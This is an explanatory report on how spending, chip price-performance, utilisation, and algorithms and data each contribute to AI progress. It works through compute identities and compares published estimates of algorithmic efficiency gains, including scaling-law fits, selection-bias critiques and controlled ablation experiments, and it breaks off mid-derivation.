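# How much hardware, system design and algorithms each contribute to AI progress, and why cloud providers design their own chips

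## What counts as hardware, system design and algorithms

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large collections of specialised chips, and they have improved for several reasons. Developers spend more on computing each year. Chip makers sell chips that do more arithmetic per dollar, and engineers connect those chips into bigger machines that waste less of their capacity. Researchers find training methods and data that get better results from the same amount of computation. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the causes into compute (which here includes hardware, software and infrastructure), algorithmic advances, and data.

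How much each one contributes matters to anyone trying to forecast or regulate AI, because chips are scarce physical goods from a handful of companies, while a better algorithm can spread to any developer who learns of it. The question also bears on why the large cloud companies, which already buy Nvidia's chips in bulk, pay to design their own.

### The work of training and running a model

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. To process text, a computer cuts it into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a row of numbers, and multiplies those rows by a series of large tables of weights. These matrix multiplications make up most of the computation. Each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition per token, so processing a token takes about two operations per weight. An operation on numbers with a decimal point is called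 a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and FLOP/s means FLOPs per second. An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor specialised for doing many of these operations in parallel. The best-known kinds are Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium.

Training adds a backward pass, in which the computer works out how much each weight contributed to the model's errors and adjusts it. This takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass. A model's training compute, the total number of operations used to train it, is therefore roughly 6 × weights × tokens, counting a token again each time it is repeated. *Estimation*, the methods page of Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of AI models, gives this rule of thumb. A hypothetical model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion training tokens would need about 6 × 10²⁴ operations.

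Besides doing arithmetic, the chip has to fetch the weights from memory. Its memory bandwidth is the number of bytes per second it can move between its memory and its arithmetic units. Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip still used as a yardstick, does about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and reads 3.35 trillion bytes per second, according to *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of Google DeepMind's textbook *How To Scale Your Model*. It therefore has to do about 300 operations for every byte it reads to keep all its arithmetic units busy.

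Generating text for a single user takes one operation per byte, far short of 300, because each 16-bit weight takes up two bytes and is used in two operations. For a hypothetical model with 30 billion weights, the H100 figures imply about 18 milliseconds to read the weights for each new token and 0.06 milliseconds to do the arithmetic. With batching, the chip processes tokens from different users together and reads the weights once for all of them. At about 300 tokens per batch, the reading and the arithmetic take about the same time.

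Unlike token generation, reading a prompt lets the chip process all the tokens at once. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, compare this phase to training. Arithmetic is often the limit in both, whereas memory is the limit in token generation. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a review, concludes that memory and software now hold the field back, rather than a shortage of compute. That conclusion therefore fits token generation much better than training.

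Large models also need more than one chip, and the chips exchange results over links called the interconnect. The DeepMind textbook gives an example in which two chips each multiply half of a pair of matrices and then swap partial sums. Each chip does 197 trillion operations per second, but the link carries only 45 billion bytes per second in each direction. The arithmetic takes longer than the swap only if the dimension split between the chips is longer than about 8,750 numbers. Below that length, the link limits the speed, and a faster chip would not finish sooner.

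### The three contributors and two identities

Hardware, in the narrow sense, is the chip and its peak speed per dollar. System design combines chips, memory, interconnect, cooling and low-level software into one working machine. Much of its effect appears in utilisation, the share of the chips' peak operations per second that a real job achieves. Epoch AI puts typical utilisation at 30–50% for large training runs and attributes the shortfall to memory bottlenecks and network delays. Algorithms are the methods that determine how many operations a given level of capability requires.

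The first identity ties money to operations:

**Training compute = spending on chip time × peak operations per dollar × utilisation**, or *C = M × P × U*.

The same calculation works without prices if someone knows which chips were used and for how many hours. The developers of ImageGPT, an OpenAI image model from 2020, reported that training took the equivalent of about 2,500 days on one Nvidia V100. Epoch AI multiplied that time by the V100's peak of 125 trillion operations per second and by an assumed utilisation of 30%, and got 8.1 × 10²¹ operations.

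A chip's price-performance, *P*, is the peak operations per second that a dollar of chip spending buys. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's economic model of AI automation, assumes that an H100 costs about $30,000 and performs 10¹⁵ operations per second. Over a year, that is roughly 10¹⁸ peak operations per dollar of the purchase price. A fuller account uses total cost of ownership, which adds power, housing and upkeep over the machine's working life. On that basis, cheaper cooling also raises *P*, so system design affects price-performance as well as utilisation.

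The second identity brings in the algorithms:

**Effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency**, or *E = C × A*.

Here *A* equals 1 in a base year and rises as methods improve. In the 2026 Epoch AI essay *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho defines algorithmic progress as a fall in the training compute needed to reach the same capability. If a new method needs 10²³ operations where the old one needed 3 × 10²³, its compute-equivalent gain is three, and such gains accumulate over time.

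*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes the same chain in two steps. Hardware price-performance converts dollars into operations, and algorithmic efficiency converts operations into model performance. Combining the two identities gives *E = M × P × U × A*. The table below applies this formula to an invented training run and doubles one term at a time.

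| Change | Spending (*M*) | Peak operations per dollar (*P*) | Utilisation (*U*) | Algorithmic efficiency (*A*) | Training compute (*C*) | Effective compute (*E*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $1 million | 10¹⁸ | 40% | 1 | 4 × 10²³ | 4 × 10²³ |
| Twice the budget | $2 million | 10¹⁸ | 40% | 1 | 8 × 10²³ | 8 × 10²³ |
| Chips twice as good per dollar | $1 million | 2 × 10¹⁸ | 40% | 1 | 8 × 10²³ | 8 × 10²³ |
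| Twice the utilisation | $1 million | 10¹⁸ | 80% | 1 | 8 × 10²³ | 8 × 10²³ |
| Algorithms twice as efficient | $1 million | 10¹⁸ | 40% | 2 | 4 × 10²³ | 8 × 10²³ |

Someone who tests only the finished models cannot tell the last four rows apart. Knowing the training compute would identify the algorithmic gain, but separating the other three also requires knowing the budget and the machine, which companies often don't disclose. The terms also differ in how much they can grow. Utilisation, for example, can double from 40% to 80% but cannot double again, because it cannot exceed 100%.

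The dollar cost of training reflects hardware, system design and algorithms together. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) reports that the operations required to train an image classifier to a fixed accuracy fell 10-fold, while the price fell 184-fold, from $2,323 to $12.60. If the two figures cover comparable work, dividing one by the other leaves a factor of about 18 for better chips, cheaper cloud computing and higher utilisation combined. The price alone does not show how much each of these contributed.

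A weakness of the second identity is that it treats *A* as a single number that applies equally to small and large training runs. Some improvements are scale-dependent, meaning that their compute-equivalent gain grows with the amount of compute. Suppose a method cuts the compute needed by a factor of two on a small run and ten on a large one. A developer who adopts it and then spends more on chips will seem to make algorithmic progress for years without inventing anything further.

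### Borderline cases

A practical way to classify an improvement is by the term it changes. Most cases are easy, but four are hard, and estimates of algorithmic progress can differ simply because researchers classify those four differently.

Kernels are small programs that run directly on the chip and carry out one step of the model's work. A better kernel usually performs the same operations faster, so it counts as system design. *FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri et al., 2026) presents a kernel for attention, the step that relates each token to the others, that reaches up to 71% of the peak speed of Nvidia's B200 chip. The kernel needed a new design because chips improve unevenly. According to the *FlashAttention-4* project page, matrix arithmetic sped up from 1 quadrillion operations per second on the H100 to 2.25 quadrillion on the B200, while the number of units that calculate exponentials,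 which attention also needs, stayed the same.

This sort of work is easy to count twice. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, imagines a company that trains at 60% utilisation and then buys more chips. The bigger cluster strains the interconnect, and utilisation drops to 40% until engineers bring it back to 60%. The engineers could fairly call that a 1.5-fold gain, but anyone who counted the new chips at 60% utilisation has already included it. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), makes the related point that much of this engineering is what makes larger models practical. Utilisation can stay flat from year to year even when engineers do a great deal of this work.

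Gains from smaller number formats could be credited to either hardware or algorithms. A number format, or precision, sets how many bits represent each number. Halving the bits roughly doubles a chip's throughput, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, and common formats have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4. The chip has to support the smaller format, and researchers have to find a way to train with less precise numbers without making the model worse. Crediting the hardware is the cleaner convention, because the gain already appears in the chip's quoted peak throughput. Byrnes warns that crediting the researchers as well would count it twice. A distortion remains under either convention, because Epoch AI's database counts an 8-bit operation the same as a 32-bit one, though the two may not be equally useful to the model.

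Most estimates count better data as part of algorithms, largely because the two are so hard to separate. Ho concedes that "algorithmic progress" is probably a misnomer for this reason. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Beren Millidge, 2025) argues that better data has contributed far more than most changes to the algorithms themselves. Gundlach is less sure, and attributes a good part of the apparent gain to using data sensibly, for instance by choosing the right amount and not repeating it many times.

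Serving software runs a finished model for its users. It batches their requests and may send prompt reading and token generation to different servers. This does not affect training compute, but it raises the utilisation of the serving machines, so it counts as system design, recorded separately from training. Distillation, in which developers train a small model on the output of a large one, also cuts running costs, but it does so by reducing the operations per token, so it belongs with algorithms and data.

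### Better chips and more chips

When people say that hardware is driving AI, they often mean that companies are buying a lot of chips, which is separate from how good each chip is. Training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* attributes this growth to more chips and longer training runs as well as better processors.

Broadcom, which helps design Google's TPUs, shipped both more of them and more powerful ones in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the number of chips rose by about 65%, to roughly 800,000, while their combined computing power doubled to the equivalent of 2 million H100s. These figures imply that the average chip was about 1.21 times as powerful as in the quarter before (2 ÷ 1.65).

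Measured with logarithms, better chips account for 28% of the doubling and the larger number of chips for 72%. Percentages don't divide the growth as cleanly. The 65% increase in quantity and the 21% increase in quality add up to 86%, and the other 14 points exist only because the extra chips were also better, so they can't be credited to either cause alone. Logarithms avoid this problem because they turn multiplication into addition: the logarithm of 2 is the logarithm of 1.65 plus the logarithm of 1.21. Epoch AI uses the same method to divide the growth of training compute among chip speed, chip numbers and training time. This property also explains why charts of AI progress so often have a logarithmic scale, on which every doubling covers the same distance, whatever its cause or starting point.

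Counting chips and counting dollars can still give different answers. If Nvidia halved the price of an unchanged chip, a fixed budget would buy twice as many. In the first identity, the gain counts as more peak operations per dollar, but a count of chips records it purely as an increase in quantity. Gains from algorithms and hardware also differ in timing. Better algorithms raise the effective compute of every chip already in place, as Epoch AI points out in *GATE*, whereas better hardware helps only those who buy the new chips.

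### The companies involved

Nvidia, the market leader, and its competitor AMD sell merchant chips, which any buyer can purchase. The large cloud providers (Amazon, Microsoft and Google) buy many accelerators, install them in data centres and rent out the computing power. They also develop in-house chips, mainly for their own data centres, usually with a design partner such as Broadcom or Marvell. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC almost always makes the chips, whoever designs them. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply the high-bandwidth memory, which Epoch AI calls the most expensive component, and TSMC joins it to the rest of the chip. The main exception is Huawei, whose chips come from a separate manufacturing chain because US export controls restricted its access to TSMC.

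AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic are at the far end, and they need the computing to train and serve their models. The roles overlap. Google designs TPUs, rents them to outside developers and trains its own Gemini models on them, so a developer that rents Google's chips also competes with Google's models.

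## Statistical estimates from past models

Researchers can't measure algorithmic progress directly, so they infer it from the release dates, training compute and performance of past models. They estimate how much of the improvement the extra compute alone would have produced, and attribute the rest to algorithms and data. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to the way economists measure productivity, as the growth in output that extra labour and capital can't explain. In both fields, any mistake about the inputs also distorts the remainder.

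### Reaching the same score with less compute

The simplest approach is to pick a level of performance and measure how much less compute later models need to reach it. In 2020 Hernandez and Brown retrained a series of published image classifiers and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, the leading classifier of 2012, had fallen 44-fold by 2019, halving about every 16 months.

The measured pace of algorithmic progress depends heavily on which performance level the researcher picks as the target. Algorithms look unimportant if the target is easy, because an early model would have reached it with somewhat more compute. They seem to account for nearly all the progress when an early model might have needed an enormous amount of compute to reach the target. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* estimates that this choice can change the measured pace about tenfold. *Algorithmic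 Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) reports a smaller but still large effect, based on the compute needed to match three older language models. That compute halved every 14.9 months for Megatron-LM, every 5.9 months for GPT-2 and every 6.9 months for Gopher.

Small samples make these estimates even less reliable. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that rate of improvement continued for a year, training would become 5¹², or about 240 million, times more efficient. Anson Ho uses this example in the 2026 review for Epoch AI to warn about trends fitted to a few data points.

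Fitting one equation to all the models avoids choosing a performance level. Erdil and Besiroglu did this for image classifiers in 2022 and found that the compute needed for a given accuracy halved every nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months. They attributed 25–70% of the improvement to algorithms. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues then used the same approach for language models.

### The fitted scaling law

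Their dataset has 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, tested on three standard collections of text. The measure of performance is the loss, which is lower the better a model predicts the next token. Earlier experiments had shown that loss falls in a regular way as a model gets more weights and more training tokens, a pattern known as a scaling law. Ho and colleagues took that law and let each part of the loss shrink with time as well:

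**L = L₀ + (G / Nᵅ) × e^(−gt) + (H / Dᵝ) × e^(−ht)**

| Term | Meaning | Value in the preferred fit (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| *L* | Loss on the test text | Recorded for each model |
| *L₀* | Loss that would remain however large the model, because text is partly unpredictable | Set to zero, because the data could not pin it down |
| *N*, *D* | Number of weights; number of training tokens | Recorded for each model |
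| *G*, *H* | Constants that set the size of the two parts of the loss | Fitted separately for each test text |
| *α* | How quickly loss falls as weights are added | 0.068 (0.045 to 0.127) |
| *β* | How quickly loss falls as tokens are added | 0.040 (0.023 to 0.062) |
| *t* | Years since the base year | Recorded for each model |
| *g* | Yearly fall in the weights part at a fixed number of weights | 0.004 (−0.058 to 0.032) |
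| *h* | Yearly fall in the data part at a fixed number of tokens | 0.036 (−0.002 to 0.080) |

A year of algorithmic progress lowers the data part of the loss as much as multiplying the dataset by e^(*h*/*β*), or about 2.5, and lowers the weights part as much as multiplying the number of weights by e^(*g*/*α*), or about 1.06. Training compute is proportional to weights times tokens, so a year of progress is worth about 2.6 times as much compute (2.5 × 1.06). At that rate, the compute needed to reach a given loss halves roughly every 8.7 months. This estimate uses the rounded coefficients. The published figure, a median over many refits to resampled data, is 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

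The 8.4-month estimate equals a gain of about 2.7 times a year, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses nearly the same range, 2 to 6 times a year. Ho and colleagues compared around 90 versions of the equation by checking how well each predicted models left out of the fit. The ten best versions gave a median of 7.8 months, with an interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months. Epoch AI's 2026 review lists a still wider interval of 1.5 to 64 times a year for the original study, recalculated on updated data.

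Only the combined effect of *g* and *h* on compute is reasonably stable. Neither coefficient is statistically distinguishable from zero by itself, and when one comes out higher in a refit, the other comes out lower. The fit therefore can't support the conclusion that almost all the progress was in the use of data, although the coefficients taken at face value suggest it.

Ho and colleagues also divided the credit between compute and algorithms in two ways. The first extends the trend from 2014 to 2023, which gives an algorithmic gain of about 22,000-fold, while the compute in actual training runs grew about a million-fold. On a logarithmic scale, compute accounts for 58% of the combined growth and algorithms for 42%. The second divides the improvement in the models' predictions using Shapley values, a technique from game theory that adds the causes in every possible order and averages what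 each one contributes. Compute gets 60–95% of the credit and algorithms 5–40%, depending on which two models are compared. For example, larger models and datasets account for 81% of the improvement between a 2012 network and GPT-3.

The 22,000-fold figure is an extrapolation, and no pair of models in the dataset shows a gain of even 10,000-fold. The largest single improvement that Ho and colleagues could isolate was the Transformer, the 2017 design behind nearly all current language models, with a compute-equivalent gain of 7.2 (interval 3.3 to 45.7). The equation also leaves out scale-dependent improvements, which later controlled training experiments found to be large.

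### When better developers train differently

The halving time depends on dividing by *β*, which is very small. If the true value is larger, progress is slower than it looks. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) gives a reason to suspect that the estimate of *β* is wrong. The fitted law assumes that all developers at a given date have equally good methods. But some have better methods than others, and developers decide how large a training run to pay for after seeing how well their methods work in small tests. Training size is then correlated with the quality of the methods, so a regression that includes only size will get its effect wrong.

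The error could make the estimate of algorithmic progress too low or too high. If the developers with the best methods also have the largest datasets, the fit will attribute gains from the methods to the data and underestimate algorithmic progress. But a developer with better methods may be able to release the leading model without a huge dataset, and so has less reason to collect one. In that case, the fit will underestimate the value of more data and overestimate algorithmic progress.

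Whitfill simulated both cases with the dates and dataset sizes from the original study and a true rate of progress of 45% a year. A correlation of 0.5 between quality and dataset size lowered the measured rate to 16.5%, and a correlation of −0.5 raised it to 93%. These results depend on how much Whitfill assumed developers differ, so they show that the bias can be large but don't establish its actual size.

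Some evidence suggests that the published estimate is too high. Experiments that vary the amount of data and keep the algorithm fixed put *β* at about 0.37, nine times the value in the table. With that *β* and the same *h*, a year of progress is worth only about 10% more data, instead of 2.5 times as much. Whitfill calls the factor of nine a first pass, since the two values could differ for many reasons. Ho and colleagues had already noticed the gap and suspected that it arose because most of their models fall in a range of compute where competing scaling laws look much alike. Anson Ho, the joint first author, later described Whitfill's objection as "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

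One way to reduce the problem is to measure the effect of compute within a family of models that a developer trains with the same methods at several sizes. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) did this with three generations of Meta's Llama models. It combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) into one capability score per model. Within the Llama families, the score rose by an average of 0.168 for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute. Across leading models in general, the score rose by 0.297 a year beyond what compute accounted for. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 and converting back from logarithms shows that this additional improvement was equivalent to multiplying compute by about 6 each year.

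That estimate again involves dividing by a small number, and it is based on only twelve models. It is 5 or 4 times a year with the first two Llama generations, but 20 times a year with Llama 3.1. Together, the confidence intervals for the three families range from 1 to 50. Ho, Denain and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but kept it because they had no strong reason to drop it.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, also compared models within the Llama 3.1 family and within Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family. They measured performance by time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes with a 50% success rate. They estimated a rate of about 3.5 times a year.

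Another remedy is to estimate each developer's advantage explicitly. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, ran a regression on 809 models from October 2022 to March 2025, with separate terms for compute, release period and developer. Matching a late-2024 score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, would have taken 7.5 times as much compute in early 2023. The midpoints of the two periods are about 1.6 years apart, so the compute needed for the same score fell by a factor of roughly 3.5 per year.

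The agreement between these two figures is weaker evidence than it appears. In the regression, the whole 7.5-fold gain had appeared by the middle period, which ended in June 2024, with no further gain in the last period. With only the ten major developers in the sample, the gain over the whole window shrinks to about 2.2-fold and is no longer statistically distinguishable from no gain. The developer terms also don't fully resolve Whitfill's objection. They remove each developer's average advantage, but among models from the same developer, those at the 90th percentile still use compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th.

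Mertens and colleagues conclude that compute explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier. They mainly compare Llama 2 70B with GPT-4.5, the best models in their first and last periods, and find that the extra compute accounts for more than the whole improvement. But estimated compute rose about 5,000-fold between those two models in a year and a half, whereas the usual fivefold yearly growth would have raised it about 13-fold. The compute figures for large proprietary models are also third-party estimates, which Mertens and colleagues consider very uncertain. Scaling remained the main cause when they left those models out, but the exact percentage deserves little weight.

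### Better data, distillation and post-training

If efficiency really improves several-fold each year, the cumulative gains are hard to believe. At Ho's best guess of 10 times a year, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, yet the two models are not that different in design. Ho thinks better data explains much of the gap, along with improvements that depend on scale.

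Developers have moved from lightly filtered web pages to heavily processed text, much of it written by other models, and they spend billions of dollars on data. None of this appears in the records the statistical studies use. A token of junk and a token from a carefully written textbook both add one to *D*, so a model that learns more from better text appears to have a better algorithm.

Distillation also makes compute harder to account for. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of the capability of the larger BERT model and took 3% as much compute to train. Comparing only those two training runs suggests a gain of about 33 times. But DistilBERT could not have existed without BERT, and the usual records leave out the compute used to train the larger model. A distilled model therefore shows how little compute a developer needs to reproduce an existing capability, but it is weak evidence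 of how much compute was needed to reach that capability first. Ho, Denain and colleagues excluded known distilled models for this reason and still found rapid progress, so distillation can't fully explain it, although developers don't always disclose when they use distillation.

Nanochat, a small open-source model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks, provides a rough check. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019 and nanochat cost $73, a 600-fold fall in seven years. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes guesses that cheaper hardware contributed a factor of 6, better use of the hardware 2.5, better learning algorithms 5 and better data 8. Algorithms and data together would then have cut the cost 40-fold, or about 1.7-fold a year. Byrnes disclaims any expertise in training such models, but the split shows that a large fall in cost is compatible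 with fairly slow progress in algorithms.

The estimates are weakest on post-training, the training a model gets after its main run on general text. Developers use it to teach models to follow instructions and, since late 2024, to reason at length before answering. Ho and colleagues deliberately covered only the main run, and Mertens and colleagues excluded reasoning models. Other studies include some of the gains from post-training, but developers publish too little about how much compute it takes for anyone to work out a reliable trend.

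The omission is probably large. Epoch AI estimates in a review that the gain from early reasoning models was roughly 10-fold on some science and mathematics tests. It also reports that the best score on its capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year since those models arrived in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Part of the difference comes from the extra computation that reasoning models do when they answer, which measures of training compute don't include.

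### Estimates published in 2026

Ho's February 2026 review for Epoch AI collects the published estimates for the main training run, which range from about 1.1 to 300 times a year when their error margins are included. Ho's own best guess, which tries to include post-training, is 10 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. This is a judgement that Ho says might change from one day to the next. The main argument for "several times a year" is that different methods and a few direct comparisons all support it. For example, a newer open model with the same training compute as GPT-3 scores far higher on a widely used knowledge test, which implies 2 to 5 times a year.

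*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI, gives an estimate at the high end. It covers the fall in compute needed to reach a capability that someone else has already reached, which is where distillation helps most. The headline figure is a 60-fold fall per year, while the median across the fitted lines is 16-fold. The overall expectation for the following year is 20-fold, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

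The latest estimate points in the opposite direction. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, October 2026) pools four earlier results into a rate of about 2.5 times a year, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5. It contains no new measurement, and the four results concern different things. One comes from the falling price of running models, one is the 8.4-month halving time, and one is about image classifiers. The fourth counts only improvements that work equally well at every scale, and comes to 9% a year. Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, a running list of its work on the subject, includes no new yearly rate since Ho's review.

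| Source | Evidence | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown (2020) | Retrained image classifiers | 1.7× | – |
| Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) | Equation fitted to image classifiers | 2.5× | 1.4–8× |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Equation fitted to language models | 2.7× | 1.8–6.3× |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) | Combined benchmarks, Llama families | 6× | 1–50× |
| Whitfill and colleagues (2025) | Time horizons, Llama and Qwen families | 3.5× | – |
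| MIRI (2025) | Overall judgement on catch-up progress | 20× | 2–200× |
| Mertens and colleagues (2026) | Regression with developer terms | 3.5× | – |
| Epoch AI (2026) | Ho's overall judgement | 10× | 2–50× |
| Tadepalli (2026) | Four earlier results pooled | 2.5× | 1.5–7.5× |

Several of the yearly figures in the table were converted from halving times or multi-year gains. The ranges are not strictly comparable, since some are 95% intervals and others 80%.

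One large 2026 dataset is hard to reconcile with the faster estimates of algorithmic progress. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the best score that developers can reach with a given amount of compute in the main training run. On four of six benchmarks, limits fitted to older models still held for newer ones, with an error below 2%. The limit kept rising only in mathematical reasoning. If algorithms were getting several times as efficient every year at everything, the same compute should have produced steadily higher scores on most of these tests, except where models were already close to the maximum. Progress may therefore be concentrated in fields such as mathematics, which developers have particularly targeted.

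Even with perfect data, estimates of algorithmic progress can depend on how it is defined. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) gives two possible definitions of the gain between 2020 and 2024. It could be the extra compute that 2020 methods would need to match 2024 results, or the compute that 2024 methods would save in matching 2020 results. The two are equal only if better methods save the same proportion of compute at every scale.

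### A growth account

Combining these rates with the growth in training compute and cost shows how much each cause adds to effective compute. The following calculation uses Epoch AI's trends as of November 2026 and is not a published estimate. Training compute grows fivefold a year, while the cost of training grows 3.5-fold. Dividing the first by the second leaves a yearly factor of about 1.43 that higher spending doesn't explain. This factor covers better chips for the money, higher utilisation, and longer training runs to the extent that the cost figures don't already include the extra time.

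If algorithmic progress is 3 times a year, effective compute grows 15-fold a year (3.5 × 1.43 × 3). Each factor's share is again calculated using logarithms. The table repeats the calculation for Ho's best guess and both ends of Ho's interval. The last two columns show how much effective compute would grow each year if training budgets stopped growing, first with algorithms improving at the same rate as before and then with algorithmic progress slowing in proportion to compute.

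| Algorithmic progress per year | Growth in effective compute | Spending | Chips, utilisation, run length | Algorithms and data | Flat spending, algorithms unaffected | Flat spending, algorithms slow too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 10× | 54% | 15% | 30% | 2.9× | 1.7× |
| 3× | 15× | 46% | 13% | 41% | 4.3× | 1.8× |
| 10× | 50× | 32% | 9% | 59% | 14× | 2.4× |
| 50× | 250× | 23% | 6% | 71% | 71× | 3.4× |

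Whether spending or algorithms contribute most depends on which rate one accepts. The residual is the smallest share in every row. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives a similar account, using annual growth factors of 1.5 for hardware, 2.5 for investment and 3 for algorithms. The resulting shares are 17%, 38% and 45%, close to the second row.

If algorithms improve threefold a year, a tenfold gain in effective compute currently takes about ten months. If training budgets levelled off while chips kept improving and algorithms continued at the same rate, progress would slow markedly but not stop, and a tenfold gain would take about 19 months.

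The more pessimistic column follows from the model of Whitfill and colleagues, in which developers discover better algorithms by running experiments, which need compute. The rate of algorithmic progress is therefore proportional to the growth rate of experimental compute. If that growth falls from 5-fold to 1.43-fold a year, the same tenfold gain takes nearly four years. The model leaves out researchers, human or artificial, as a separate source of progress, an assumption that Whitfill and colleagues call contestable. If AI systems can find better algorithms without many large experiments, progress would be closer to the optimistic column, or even faster.

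The difference between the two columns also shows why the shares are weak evidence about cause. Spending has a share of 46%, but the other 54% of the growth may also depend on it. Money pays for the experiments and for the researchers, whose number at OpenAI has grown about 2.3-fold a year by one estimate that Tadepalli uses. It also pays for expert-written data, whose benefits the account attributes to algorithms. Better algorithms, in turn, help attract money for large training runs by making them more worthwhile.

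Some algorithms may also be valuable only because compute keeps growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an extreme case in which new methods help only while there is enough compute to exploit them, so capabilities eventually stagnate once compute stops growing. Past data can't rule this out, since compute has grown throughout. But developers may have favoured methods that suit ever-larger training runs because they expected compute to keep growing. With a fixed amount, they might look for methods that get more out of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

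## Controlled training experiments

The statistical studies depend on whatever models developers happened to release. A newer model usually differs from an older one in size, data, design and training method all at once, so researchers have to estimate the effect of each difference by fitting an equation. In an experiment, they train models that differ in only one component, then compare how much compute each needs to reach the same loss. The ratio is that component's compute-equivalent gain. Training dozens of large models this way would be very expensive, so the published experiments use very small ones.

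In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find the inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023. In small models, they could account for less than 100-fold. They argue that most of the rest came from two changes whose benefits grow with the size of the training run.

### Changing one component at a time

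Gundlach and colleagues started from a Transformer with 3.6 million weights. They replaced one component at a time with an alternative, usually an older one, and adjusted the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. They then recorded the compute needed to bring the loss down to 5.3, the lowest level that every version reached.

| Component | Purpose | Change | Gain |
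|---|---|---|---|
| Activation function | Lets the network represent more than straight-line relationships | GeLU to SwiGLU | 1.17× |
| Positional encoding | Tells the model where each token stands in the text | Sinusoidal to rotary | 1.44× |
| Position of normalisation | Keeps numbers inside the network in a workable range | After each layer to before it | 1.87× |
| Type of normalisation | Same purpose | LayerNorm to RMSNorm | 1.09× |
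| Learning-rate schedule | Changes the size of training steps over time | Several common schedules | Under 1.05× |
| Optimiser | Turns measured errors into changes to the weights | SGD to AdamW | 1.67× |

These gains overlap. Multiplied together, the separate gains from the activation function, positional encoding, normalisation and schedule imply that a modern Transformer should be 3.55 times as efficient as one built to the 2017 recipe. When Gundlach and colleagues reversed all of those changes together, they found that the modern Transformer was only 1.33 times as efficient.

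Gundlach and colleagues also compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, the leading type of language model before 2017. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries a running memory forward, whereas a Transformer relates all the tokens to one another at once. The modern Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM, which was a smaller gain than the predicted 21.7 times. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would probably perform worse than it did in a Model T because the other parts no longer suit it. Removing one modern component from a modern network may do similar damage and so exaggerate what that component contributed. Multiplying the gains reported in separate papers therefore tends to overestimate total progress.

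Other research estimates that mixture-of-experts designs, which use only a few of the model's many sub-networks for each token, contribute a factor of 2. Better datasets contribute a factor of about 3, and better ways of cutting text into tokens about 1.6. Multiplying these by the measured 7.9 gives a 76-fold gain, which is still 290 times smaller than 22,000.

### Why a gain can grow with compute

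To test whether scale could account for the gap, Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million weights and LSTMs with 1.6 million to 20.5 million. They estimated that no model could get the loss below 1.9, so they subtracted 1.9 from each loss. The remaining loss was proportional to C^(−0.067) for the LSTM and C^(−0.093) for the modern Transformer, where *C* is training compute. The Transformer therefore benefits more from each increase in compute.

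Suppose a Transformer uses compute *C* and an LSTM needs *C′* to match it. The remaining loss is *A* × *C′*^(−*a*) for the LSTM and *B* × *C*^(−*b*) for the Transformer. Setting the two equal and solving for the ratio gives:

**Gain = C′ / C = (A / B)^(1/a) × C^(b/a − 1)**

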